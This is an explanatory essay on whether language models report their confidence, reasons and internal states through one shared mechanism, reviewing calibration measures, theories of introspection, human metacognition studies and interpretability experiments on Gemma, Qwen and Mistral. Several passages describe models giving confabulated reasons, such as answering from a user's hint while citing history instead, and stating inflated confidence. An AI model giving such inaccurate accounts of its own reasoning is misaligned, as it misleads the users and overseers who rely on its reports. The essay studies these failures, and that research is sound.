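# Do language models report their confidence and their reasons through one shared mechanism?

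## Three kinds of self-report and what sharing a mechanism would mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then adjust it, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and answer in ways that people prefer. These models can write about many subjects, including themselves. A self-report is a statement that a model makes about its own confidence, reasons, internal state or habits.

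Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Canberra." The model answers Canberra. When the user asks how sure it is, it replies that it is 90% sure, which is its stated confidence. When asked why it gave that answer, it replies that it recalled how Australia built Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. That explanation is its stated reasons. When asked whether it noticed anything unusual in its own processing, it replies that it did not, which is an internal-state report.

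The replies may have different sources, even though they read as if they all came from one ability to look inward and describe what is there. The 90% might reflect how strongly the network favoured Canberra over other cities, the story might come from what people have written about Canberra, and the last reply might be a stock phrase learned in post-training. If one mechanism produces all three, a model that reports its confidence reliably probably reports its reasons reliably too, and training that improves one kind of report should help the others. If the mechanisms are separate, each kind needs its own tests and training.

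### What would make each reply accurate

No single answer can show that "90% sure" was wrong. A stated confidence concerns a whole class of answers: of all those to which the model attaches 90%, nine in ten should be right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Researchers usually measure it by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

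ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number overall. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions. It gives a confidence of 90% on 60 of them and gets 45 right, or 75%. On the other 40 it gives 60% and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The stated figures are off by 11 percentage points on average, here always on the high side.

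A user deciding which answers to double-check needs discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model in the example got 67 answers right and 33 wrong. Across all possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 37% and the two tie in 48%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

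A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If the same model had given 67% on every question, its ECE would have been zero and its AUC 0.5, so its confidence would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. If it had given 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one, its AUC would have been 1 and its ECE about 0.33.

Neither ECE nor AUC measures self-knowledge alone. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how far models monitor and regulate their own processing, points out that ECE mixes discrimination with the general level of confidence and depends on where one draws the bins, while AUC depends partly on how well the model does the task itself. Psychologists often use the ratio meta-d′/d′ instead. d′ measures how well a subject tells the alternatives apart, and meta-d′ is the d′ that would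 account for the subject's confidence ratings if those ratings used all the information behind the decisions. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all of that information, and a lower ratio means that they lose some of it. The survey cites results by Cacioli in which AUC and this ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can matter a good deal.

The standard for stated reasons is faithfulness, the degree to which the reasons match what drove the answer. The history of Canberra can be true even if it played no part in the answer. One way to check is to rerun the question with "I think it's Sydney" in place of the user's remark. If the model then answers Sydney, the remark was driving the answer, and the account of the compromise was a confabulation, which is a plausible account of oneself that does not come from the state or cause it describes.

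An internal-state report is accurate if it matches what is happening in the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, so checking one requires examining those activations. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from the activations, such as whether the coming answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and watch what changes in the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and patching replaces activations with those from another run. Concept injection applies steering to self-report. The experimenter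 adds a vector that stands for a concept and asks the model whether it notices anything.

### When an accurate report counts as introspection

A self-report can be accurate even if the model doesn't examine its own internal state. For example, a model might report 90% confidence in its answer about a capital city only because text about language models describes them as good at naming capitals. Definitions of introspection are meant to exclude such cases, but they differ in how much they exclude.

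Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, offer a deliberately light definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In their first case, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a six-line poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps, which included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most plausibly imitates what human writers say about their work. Their second case concerns sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The user sets it when calling the model, so the model cannot have memorised it. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro described its recent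 responses as consistent and focused and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct report as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text on which the model based its estimate.

The objection is that anyone could have made that estimate by reading the same text. A stricter standard therefore requires privileged access, which is information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer with the same inputs and behavioural data cannot. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li (2024) counts a model as having privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model does, given equal resources for training and answering, and given access to the first model's inputs and outputs. A model gains no advantage under this rule by running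 itself on a question and commenting on the result, because the second model could run it too. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Song and colleagues also require the self-report to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Models can succeed at one kind of introspection experiment without using their own internal states. In these experiments, models predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations, and earlier work took success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on only the initial encoding of the input words, before any layer had processed them, and the probes matched or beat the models. The labels could therefore be recovered from the question alone.

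Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense, which needs what they call second-order computation, in which one state represents something about another. A language model uses its activations for everything it computes, including whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow beyond a certain size would detect many interventions correctly, through a direct causal path, without representing anything as a state of the system. Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They also acknowledge that on a different family of views, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they apply to others,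 and that this sort of introspection is easier to achieve. Comșa and Shanahan's definition belongs to that family, so part of the disagreement is over what "introspection" means. Privileged access is a more useful standard than second-order computation for comparing kinds of self-report, because an experimenter can measure it.

Whether self-reports are introspective is a separate question from whether they share a mechanism. If a model answered every question about its confidence, reasons or states by imitating how humans describe themselves, one mechanism would produce all three kinds of report, and none of them would be introspective.

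### First-order and second-order accounts of confidence

The difference between first-order and second-order computation can be stated exactly for confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models a person who judges whether a stimulus is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person's senses supply a noisy internal value, X_act, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ². The person answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that this answer matches d, given the internal evidence.

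On a first-order account, the same internal value, X, produces both the answer and the confidence. If left and right are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of rightward motion as 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)). With σ = 1, a value of 1 leads to the answer "right" with confidence 0.88, and a value of 0.05 leads to the same answer with confidence 0.52. Confidence never drops below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed the answer. So a purely first-order system cannot give an answer while judging it to be wrong.

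People can recognize their own errors, often within moments of pressing the wrong button. One explanation is that evidence keeps arriving after the decision. If someone answers "right" based on a value of 0.5 and then receives a further sample of −1.5, the total becomes −1 and confidence in the answer falls to 0.12. The second-order account instead bases confidence on separate evidence, X_conf, which is correlated with X_act, the evidence behind the decision. The person infers how likely the decision was to be right from X_conf, the answer already given and the known reliability of both sources. Mathematically, this is the same inference one would make about somebody else's answer. The answer itself also counts as evidence. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 0.7 even when X_conf was neutral, because the decision process was usually reliable. When the two sources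 are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the second-order account reduces to the first-order one.

The accounts are hard to distinguish by behaviour. Under all of them, clearer stimuli raise confidence after right answers and lower it after wrong ones, so this pattern doesn't favour any account. Comparing ratings given before and after the answer is more informative. If the answer is itself evidence for confidence, ratings given after it should better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that found this.

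In the trivia example, a first-order 90% would come directly from the margin by which Canberra beat Sydney. A second-order 90% would come from a further computation that takes "Canberra" as an input and weighs it against its own evidence. Only the second-order account includes an evaluator that other self-reports might plausibly use too. The margin between the two cities' scores carries no information about whether the user's remark caused the answer or whether somebody has tampered with the activations.

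### Four things "one mechanism" could mean

The reports could draw on the same internal signal even if separate components put it into words. Suppose weak recall of a fact leaves a trace in the residual stream. One set of components might turn that trace into "60% sure", another into "I was partly guessing", and a third into a report that something seemed off.

Alternatively, different kinds of self-report could share a route but carry different signals. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out some function. These components can include attention heads, which move information between token positions in a transformer. A single readout circuit might put into words whatever internal state the question is about, such as recall strength or the influence of the user's remark. Researchers have begun to trace the circuits behind stated confidence, which makes it possible to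 investigate whether those circuits also produce other self-reports.

A third possibility is that a model learns one confident, tidy and bland way of describing itself and applies it to every question about itself, without reading its internal states. It could learn this during post-training, when the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones with orderly explanations, and developers may discourage talk of strange inner events.

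Finally, "one mechanism" could mean that models learn self-report as one skill, so training that improves part of it improves the whole. This could be true under many different arrangements of signals and circuits. The table lists what we would expect under each meaning.

| What the reports share | Errors | Disabling the shared part | Training one kind of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal signal | Reports fail on the same questions, wherever the signal misleads | Every report that uses the signal gets worse, and answers may too | Others improve only if training sharpens the signal itself |
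| A readout circuit | Reports fail together even where probes still find the right information | All reports get worse while answers stay as good as before | Others improve if training improves the circuit |
| Habits from post-training | Reports lean the same way on every question, such as towards too much assurance | The tone of all reports shifts, but none becomes more or less informative | Tone and calibration shift elsewhere, discrimination does not |
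| One trainable skill | Models that are good at one kind of report are good at the others | No firm prediction, since a skill can rest on many parts | Untrained kinds improve in substance as well as tone |

More than one of these meanings can hold at once, and each kind of evidence can mislead in a typical way. Two kinds of self-report can be wrong on the same questions just because those questions are hard, so a fair comparison holds difficulty constant. A lesion that damages the model's answers will also damage its self-reports, so lesion results are weak evidence unless the answers stay intact. When training one kind of self-report improves another, the model may have changed only its manner. For example, an overconfident model that learns to give lower numbers everywhere improves its expected calibration error (ECE) without learning anything new about itself. Gains in discrimination,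 meaning better separation of right answers from wrong ones, are harder to explain this way.

Steyvers and colleagues test whether two confidence tasks share a representation by looking for transfer, meaning improvement on a task the model wasn't trained on. In one task, the model gives a numerical confidence in an answer; in the other, it picks which of two questions it is more likely to get right. If the model forms a single hidden confidence value and expresses it in both formats, training on one format should help with the other. Transfer to a very different task is good evidence that the tasks have something in common, but a lack of transfer could mean only that training changed the last step, where the model puts a shared signal into a particular form of words.

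### Evidence from people

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that lead to their judgments. In one study, summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, passers-by judged a row of clothing items. The experimenters randomised the positions, yet people chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices from general theories about what plausibly causes what. A model that follows the user's hint but cites the history of Canberra as its reason would be doing something similar.

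How widely the result applies is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking experiment have misunderstood what introspection is supposed to be about. Someone can be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings but right about which pair they prefer, or how strongly. The point also applies to models.

People do better at reporting confidence, and experiments of all the kinds in the table have tested whether they use a general mechanism or task-specific ones. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) tested whether errors of self-assessment are correlated across tasks. They gave 181 students four tasks: remembering word pairs, general knowledge, comparing numbers of dots, and a working-memory exercise. Students with a high meta-d′/d′ in one task tended to have a high one in another. The correlations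 ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly above zero. A general factor would explain between 7% and 48% of the variation, depending on the pair of tasks. With only 40 trials per task, the estimates depend on a statistical model that pools information across students. When the researchers estimated each student separately, only two of the six correlations held up.

Evidence from disabling one part of the system comes from patients with brain damage. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) tested seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex. On a dot-comparison task whose difficulty adjusted to each person, the patients' meta-d′/d′ was 0.46, against 0.88 in healthy volunteers. On a word-memory task it was essentially normal, at 1.04 against 1.09. So confidence about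 perception depends on something that confidence about memory does not need. The study cannot show that confidence about memory also has a separate component of its own, because it tested only seven patients and found only one pattern of loss.

Evidence from training suggests the opposite. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), 61 people judged which of two images was brighter over eight sessions. Those who received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy became better calibrated than those who received feedback on their performance, and the gain extended to a memory task they had not trained on. This is a single study of modest size, and it doesn't cleanly separate habit from skill, because part of the gain came from a change in people's overall confidence. That change came first,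 and later improvements in meta-d′/d′ partly followed from it.

People's confidence judgments draw partly on a common resource and partly on processes specific to the task, in proportions that vary with the measure. These experiments compare confidence across tasks, but none of them compares people's confidence with their accounts of their reasons. Even less is known about language models. Liu and colleagues knew of no work that had tested whether metacognition in models relies on a single global mechanism or several specific ones, although Cacioli's early results suggest that a model's metacognitive efficiency varies from one subject area to another.

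## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model that states 90% confidence in its answer about Canberra could arrive at that figure in two ways. It could review the question and answer when the user asks for its confidence, or it could judge the answer while writing it and later put that stored judgment into words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these, calling the first "just-in-time" computation and the second "cached retrieval". The difference matters to the question of whether self-reports share a mechanism, because a process that reviews an answer on demand could in principle look for its causes as well as its quality, while retrieval can supply only what the model stored.

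### The newline and the colon

Most of the experiments concern Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model whose weights Google has published. The model first answered several thousand trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question again with its own answer, followed by a newline and instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:". Gemma's ratings somewhat distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71, and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12.

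Gemma generates the rating from the final colon's residual stream at the last layer. The request for a rating comes after the newline that follows the answer. Attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions but not later ones, so the activations at that newline cannot be a response to the request. If they contain a confidence signal that the model later uses, the model formed it before the request.

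The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which might cue it to evaluate the answer. The design can therefore show that Gemma evaluates an answer before it processes the request, but not quite that it does so whenever it answers a question.

### Following the signal through Gemma

The researchers first computed a steering direction by subtracting Gemma's average activations for 25 answers it had rated "No chance" from its average activations for 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were right, so the direction reflects confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it at the newline raised Gemma's ratings of other answers and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering did nothing at the token right after the newline or at an earlier colon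 in the instructions, so its effect depends on the position. Steering at the last token of the answer also worked, but that result is hard to interpret because the change could alter the answer itself as well as how the model evaluates it.

Steering shows that a signal at the newline can change the rating. Patching tests whether the newline's normal contents are enough to produce one. The researchers took 200 answers with high ratings and replaced the input for every answer token with an average over other trials, which removed the information about what the answer was. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activations at a single position and layer. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, so a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, for example, would rise to about 0.27. Restoring the next token recovered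 nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon recovered almost all of the lost confidence, but only at late layers, where the network is about to turn the colon's activations directly into the rating.

Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the information at a given position to produce its rating. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one position and layer with their average over 50 high-rated and 50 low-rated trials, which removes whatever is specific to the current answer. Ablating the newline partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25, and ablating the colon did so after layer 30. Ablating the token after the newline had no effect.

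These results would also occur if the newline held a compressed copy of the answer and later layers computed the confidence from it. To rule this out, the researchers swapped newline activations between questions, leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. Gemma's rating of a high-rated answer fell when the activations came from a question it had rated low, and the opposite swap raised a low rating. Because any foreign activations might disturb a rating, the researchers also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings. If the newline held only the answer's content, these swaps should have shifted ratings just as much. They shifted ratings less, and the difference between the two kinds of swap was largest at layer 26. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

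To trace how the signal travels, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention between chosen positions, 12 layers at a time. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than the control, which blocked its attention to the token after the newline. The colon therefore doesn't work out confidence from the question and answer, though the simplest on-demand account requires that it does. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. This layer order fits a signal that passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

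A common worry about such interventions is that they push the network into states it never enters on its own, so that any effect is just a malfunction. The stronger steering did move the activations at the newline outside their usual range, although Kumaran and colleagues report that their interventions stayed within natural variation. The steered activations had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to their original values, compared with the usual 0.998 to 1 between trials. A better answer to the worry is that the same interventions moved the activations at the next token, the control position, about as far without changing the ratings.

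### Other routes to the rating

Restoring the newline brought back only a quarter of the lost confidence. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because the researchers repair one position at one layer while the corrupted answer still affects the others. But some results suggest the signal also takes other routes. In the long prompt, more than 100 tokens separate the newline from the final colon, and cutting the direct link between the two had no effect. Cutting every later token off from the newline did change 20% of ratings, so the signal probably passes through the tokens in between.

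Those tokens may also contribute something of their own. When the researchers cut all later positions off from the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline keep access, 40% still changed. Some later tokens, including the instructions that ask for a rating, apparently get some information directly from the answer. Some on-demand computation could therefore take place at those tokens, even though none seems to take place at the final colon.

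In a follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was right. After the researchers corrupted the answer tokens, restoring the newline recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But ablating the newline in an intact prompt made no difference. Ablating the last answer token greatly reduced this ability, and ablating both reduced it further. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The newline and the last answer token evidently carry overlapping information, so the model can still use one when it loses the other.

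Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant route to stated confidence, though not the only one. Their experiments are strong evidence that the route exists but weaker evidence that it dominates, because four in five ratings stayed the same when no later token could attend to the newline.

### How far the rating goes beyond token probabilities

The simplest possibility is that the newline stores how strongly the model favoured its own words. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, and researchers usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. If confidence comes from the same signal that produced the answer, as a first-order account holds, log-probabilities should explain most of the rating, because they are the closest available measure of that signal.

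They explain little of it. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer in six ways: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. All six together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence. The researchers then added the activations at the newline to the same regression and counted only the improvement:

R²_unique = R²_both − R²_log-probabilities

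At layer 40, the stored representation explained a further 38% of the variance in stated confidence, nearly four times as much as the token probabilities explained.

Another experiment also suggests that Gemma's confidence rating doesn't come from the signal that produced its answer. Gemma generates the first word of its answer from the colon just before it. Steering, patching and ablation at that colon had no effect on the rating, though they should have changed it if the rating came from that signal. An answer's probability and the model's stated confidence can also change separately during a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a follow-up message labelled "persist" tended to make the model's answer more probable without raising its stated confidence, and this pattern held in all 24 units tested.

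This favours a second-order account, in which the model evaluates the finished answer using partly separate evidence. A first-order account is still possible, because some of the extra 38% could be ordinary evidence for the answer that the log-probabilities measure badly. Log-probabilities measure how likely a particular wording was, and a model may split probability between two wordings of an answer it is certain of. The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers at which changing the newline changes the rating, so it may include information that the model never uses.

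Error detection is a harder test for the first-order account, which in its pure form can't explain it. In the follow-up study, Gemma always wrote its most probable next token. When asked to check its answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Log-probabilities didn't predict which errors it would catch (AUC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence did (0.74), and a probe on the newline, which comes before the request to check, was more accurate (0.89). These results rule out a plain readout of token probabilities, but not a system that keeps gathering the same kind of evidence after it has answered.

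### Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small

The newline had the same role in Gemma when Kumaran and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, and when they used mathematics or multiple-choice questions instead of trivia. It also had this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers. Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen, but the newline still influenced the rating at earlier layers than the final colon did, and the token after the newline had no comparable effect.

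Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, is a harder case because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low ratings to work with. Restoring the newline after the answer recovered a substantial part of the lost confidence, and swaps shifted the rating, mainly upwards, but ablating the newline had no effect. Probes suggest that this is because, after long reasoning, the model can draw information about the coming rating from several places. That information built up during the reasoning, and the last reasoning token held about as much of it as the newline did.

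A model can have a usable signal at the newline and still state an unreliable rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at near chance on questions where probes of the activations still separate them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is right.

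### From confidence to action

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence governs a model's decision to abstain from answering as well as the rating it states. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and at first required the models to pick one. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and used another prompt to ask the models to state their confidence. They then posed the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The decision to abstain could not have influenced either measure of confidence, because both were taken before the fifth option was added.

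GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its earlier confidence, measured by option probabilities, was the best predictor of when it would abstain. The standardised effect was 0.99, so a rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7. That effect was roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, of how easily a search could find relevant text, or of the question's topic and wording. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 77%, compared with about 38% for Gemma, so the two models have very different thresholds for answering. Confidence alone was still far from fully predicting GPT-4o's choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is perfect prediction.

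To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token before its answer. They built the steering direction by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best option to abstaining with questions on which it barely did. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible pathways, the researchers attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

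The swing in abstention is very large, but the mediation figures are less informative than they look. Gemma's output is whichever of the five options has the highest probability, so moving probability from "abstain" to the other options is almost the same as producing an answer. The steering direction also came from the margin between "abstain" and the other options. The experiment establishes that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in being right rather than a general readiness to answer.

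In the last part of the study, the prompt told each model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's earlier confidence and the threshold had almost equal standardised effects on whether it abstained (1.09 and 1.03). But GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. With a confidence of 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%.

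In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the option probabilities, and the two measures correlated only moderately (0.32 to 0.43). Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct less well than the option probabilities did (AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75), so better information about correctness doesn't explain its link to abstention.

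Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied eight models that first answered questions and rated their answers, then later chose whether to commit to those answers or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any option to abstain, predicted the later choice with an AUC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that the rating expresses readiness to stand by an answer more than an estimate that the answer is right. This qualifies the second-order reading of the newline, because the signal there may well come from a separate evaluation of the answer, but that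 evaluation need not be accurate.

In the abstention study, a probe at the colon before the answer explained 39% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, which does not fit easily with the route from answer to newline to colon. In the trivia experiments, the same position explained only about 20% and had no causal effect on the rating. The question format probably accounts for the difference. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the candidate answers, so the model can assess them before it picks one, but with an open question it has no answer to assess until it has written one. If this explanation is right, the evaluation forms wherever the model first has an answer to evaluate, rather than specifically at the newline.

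### What the stored evaluation leaves out

If the user's remark, "I think it's Canberra", decided the model's answer, it must have done so at or before the colon that precedes the answer. In the trivia experiments, changing the activations at that colon did not change the rating, which depended on an evaluation of the finished answer. The remark might well raise that evaluation, since the newline after the answer can draw on everything before it, but a reader can't tell from a rating of 90% whether it came from recall alone or partly from the user's encouragement.

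In the swap experiments, activations from one question shifted the rating of an answer to another, even though the two had only their length in common. So the signal at the final colon is a degree of confidence general enough to apply to any answer, and it doesn't record which facts, hints or associations produced that answer. The error-detection study found slightly more information at the newline. When Gemma revised a wrong answer, a probe there predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUC of 0.61, while Gemma's own ratings were close to chance. But this information concerns whether the model has a better answer available, not why it gave the first one.

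The residual stream at Gemma's newline has 5,376 dimensions and may hold much besides confidence, perhaps including traces of what led to the answer. None of these experiments looked for such traces or showed that the model uses them to compute its rating. When a user asks why the model said Canberra, its explanation has to draw on information from somewhere else.

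## Why stated confidence differs from the chance of being right

Gemma evaluates its answer and later turns that evaluation into a rating, but the rating is useful only if it tracks the chance of being right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only half the time. The network may have no information about which answers are wrong. It may have that information but not use it to produce the number. Or it may use the information but put it on the wrong scale, so that it ranks the answers correctly from least to most likely to be right but gives numbers that are too high. Researchers try to distinguish these faults by comparing the stated number with what a probe can read from the activations.

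### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) made this comparison for three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their most detailed results are for Qwen 2.5 7B before post-training. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and another asked only how sure it was that it could. They measured the model's chance of success on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

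A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates. The weights define a direction, and the prediction depends only on how far the activations lie along it. The probe for accuracy reached an R² of 0.55 on new questions, meaning it explained 55% of the variation in how often the model was right. The probe for stated confidence reached 0.85. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about whether the model will succeed, even when nobody asks for it.

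To compare the two directions, Miao and Ungar used cosine similarity:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u and v are the weight vectors of the two probes. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions picked at random are close to a right angle, so the probes' directions were about as unrelated as chance would make them.

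If two directions are orthogonal, pushing the activations along one does not change the reading on the other. Miao and Ungar steered models along a confidence direction and confirmed that it controls the stated number. Mistral 7B's average confidence on mathematics problems was 65% without steering. The strongest upward push raised it to 99%, and the strongest downward push lowered it to 23%. A direction built from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, though only slightly in Qwen.

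Accuracy and confidence can be related from one question to the next even if the directions that represent them are orthogonal. On a chart of people's heights and weights, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people are usually heavier. Similarly, a network could store its chance of success along one direction and its confidence along another, and the two values could still rise and fall together. A later layer could also read from one direction and write to the other.

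Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks with ten directions for each quantity, and these provide better evidence of separation than the angle does. The accuracy directions explained at most about 6% of the variance in stated confidence, and removing all ten left the confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its original R². However, these checks cover only linear relationships, and the ten accuracy directions explained at most about 30% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 55% for the original probe. The accuracy signal also need not be self-knowledge, because some questions look hard from their wording. Singh and colleagues showed, for other labels, that a probe can sometimes predict a label from the words of the question alone.

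Asking for a confidence rating and a solution in the same prompt seemed to reverse the relation between the confidence and accuracy directions. Miao and Ungar computed the confidence direction by subtracting the mean activations for low-confidence questions from the mean for high-confidence ones, and computed the accuracy direction the same way. The two directions agreed slightly when the prompt asked only for a rating (cosine +0.26 at layer 21) but were largely opposed when it asked for both (cosine −0.63 at layer 15). Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem is treated as a sign of confidence.

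The experiment doesn't quite support that name. The joint prompt asked for the rating first and the solution second, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, so only the instructions had changed. The directions also depend on how the model rated its answers and which ones it got wrong. If it gave its highest ratings to the questions it most often got wrong, subtracting the average activations would automatically produce opposed directions.

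Miao and Ungar could still use the accuracy signal to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they used a probe to estimate the model's chance of success and steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral. The researchers made this connection for the models, using a probe they had trained on known results.

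### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of the network that produce the inflated number in two small post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its own answers from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the prompt with the correct answer in place of the model's own. They measured confidence just before the model wrote its rating, as the gap between the average scores it gave to high numbers (70 to 99) and low numbers (0 to 30).

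Putting in the correct answer sometimes made confidence fall sharply. The researchers used these cases to search for the components that had kept it high. These were mainly MLP blocks, which transform the vector at each token position separately, along with a few attention heads, and most were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for two other sets. About 3,000 of the network's 528,000 internal connections were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high numbers, and cutting them removed about three quarters of that preference.

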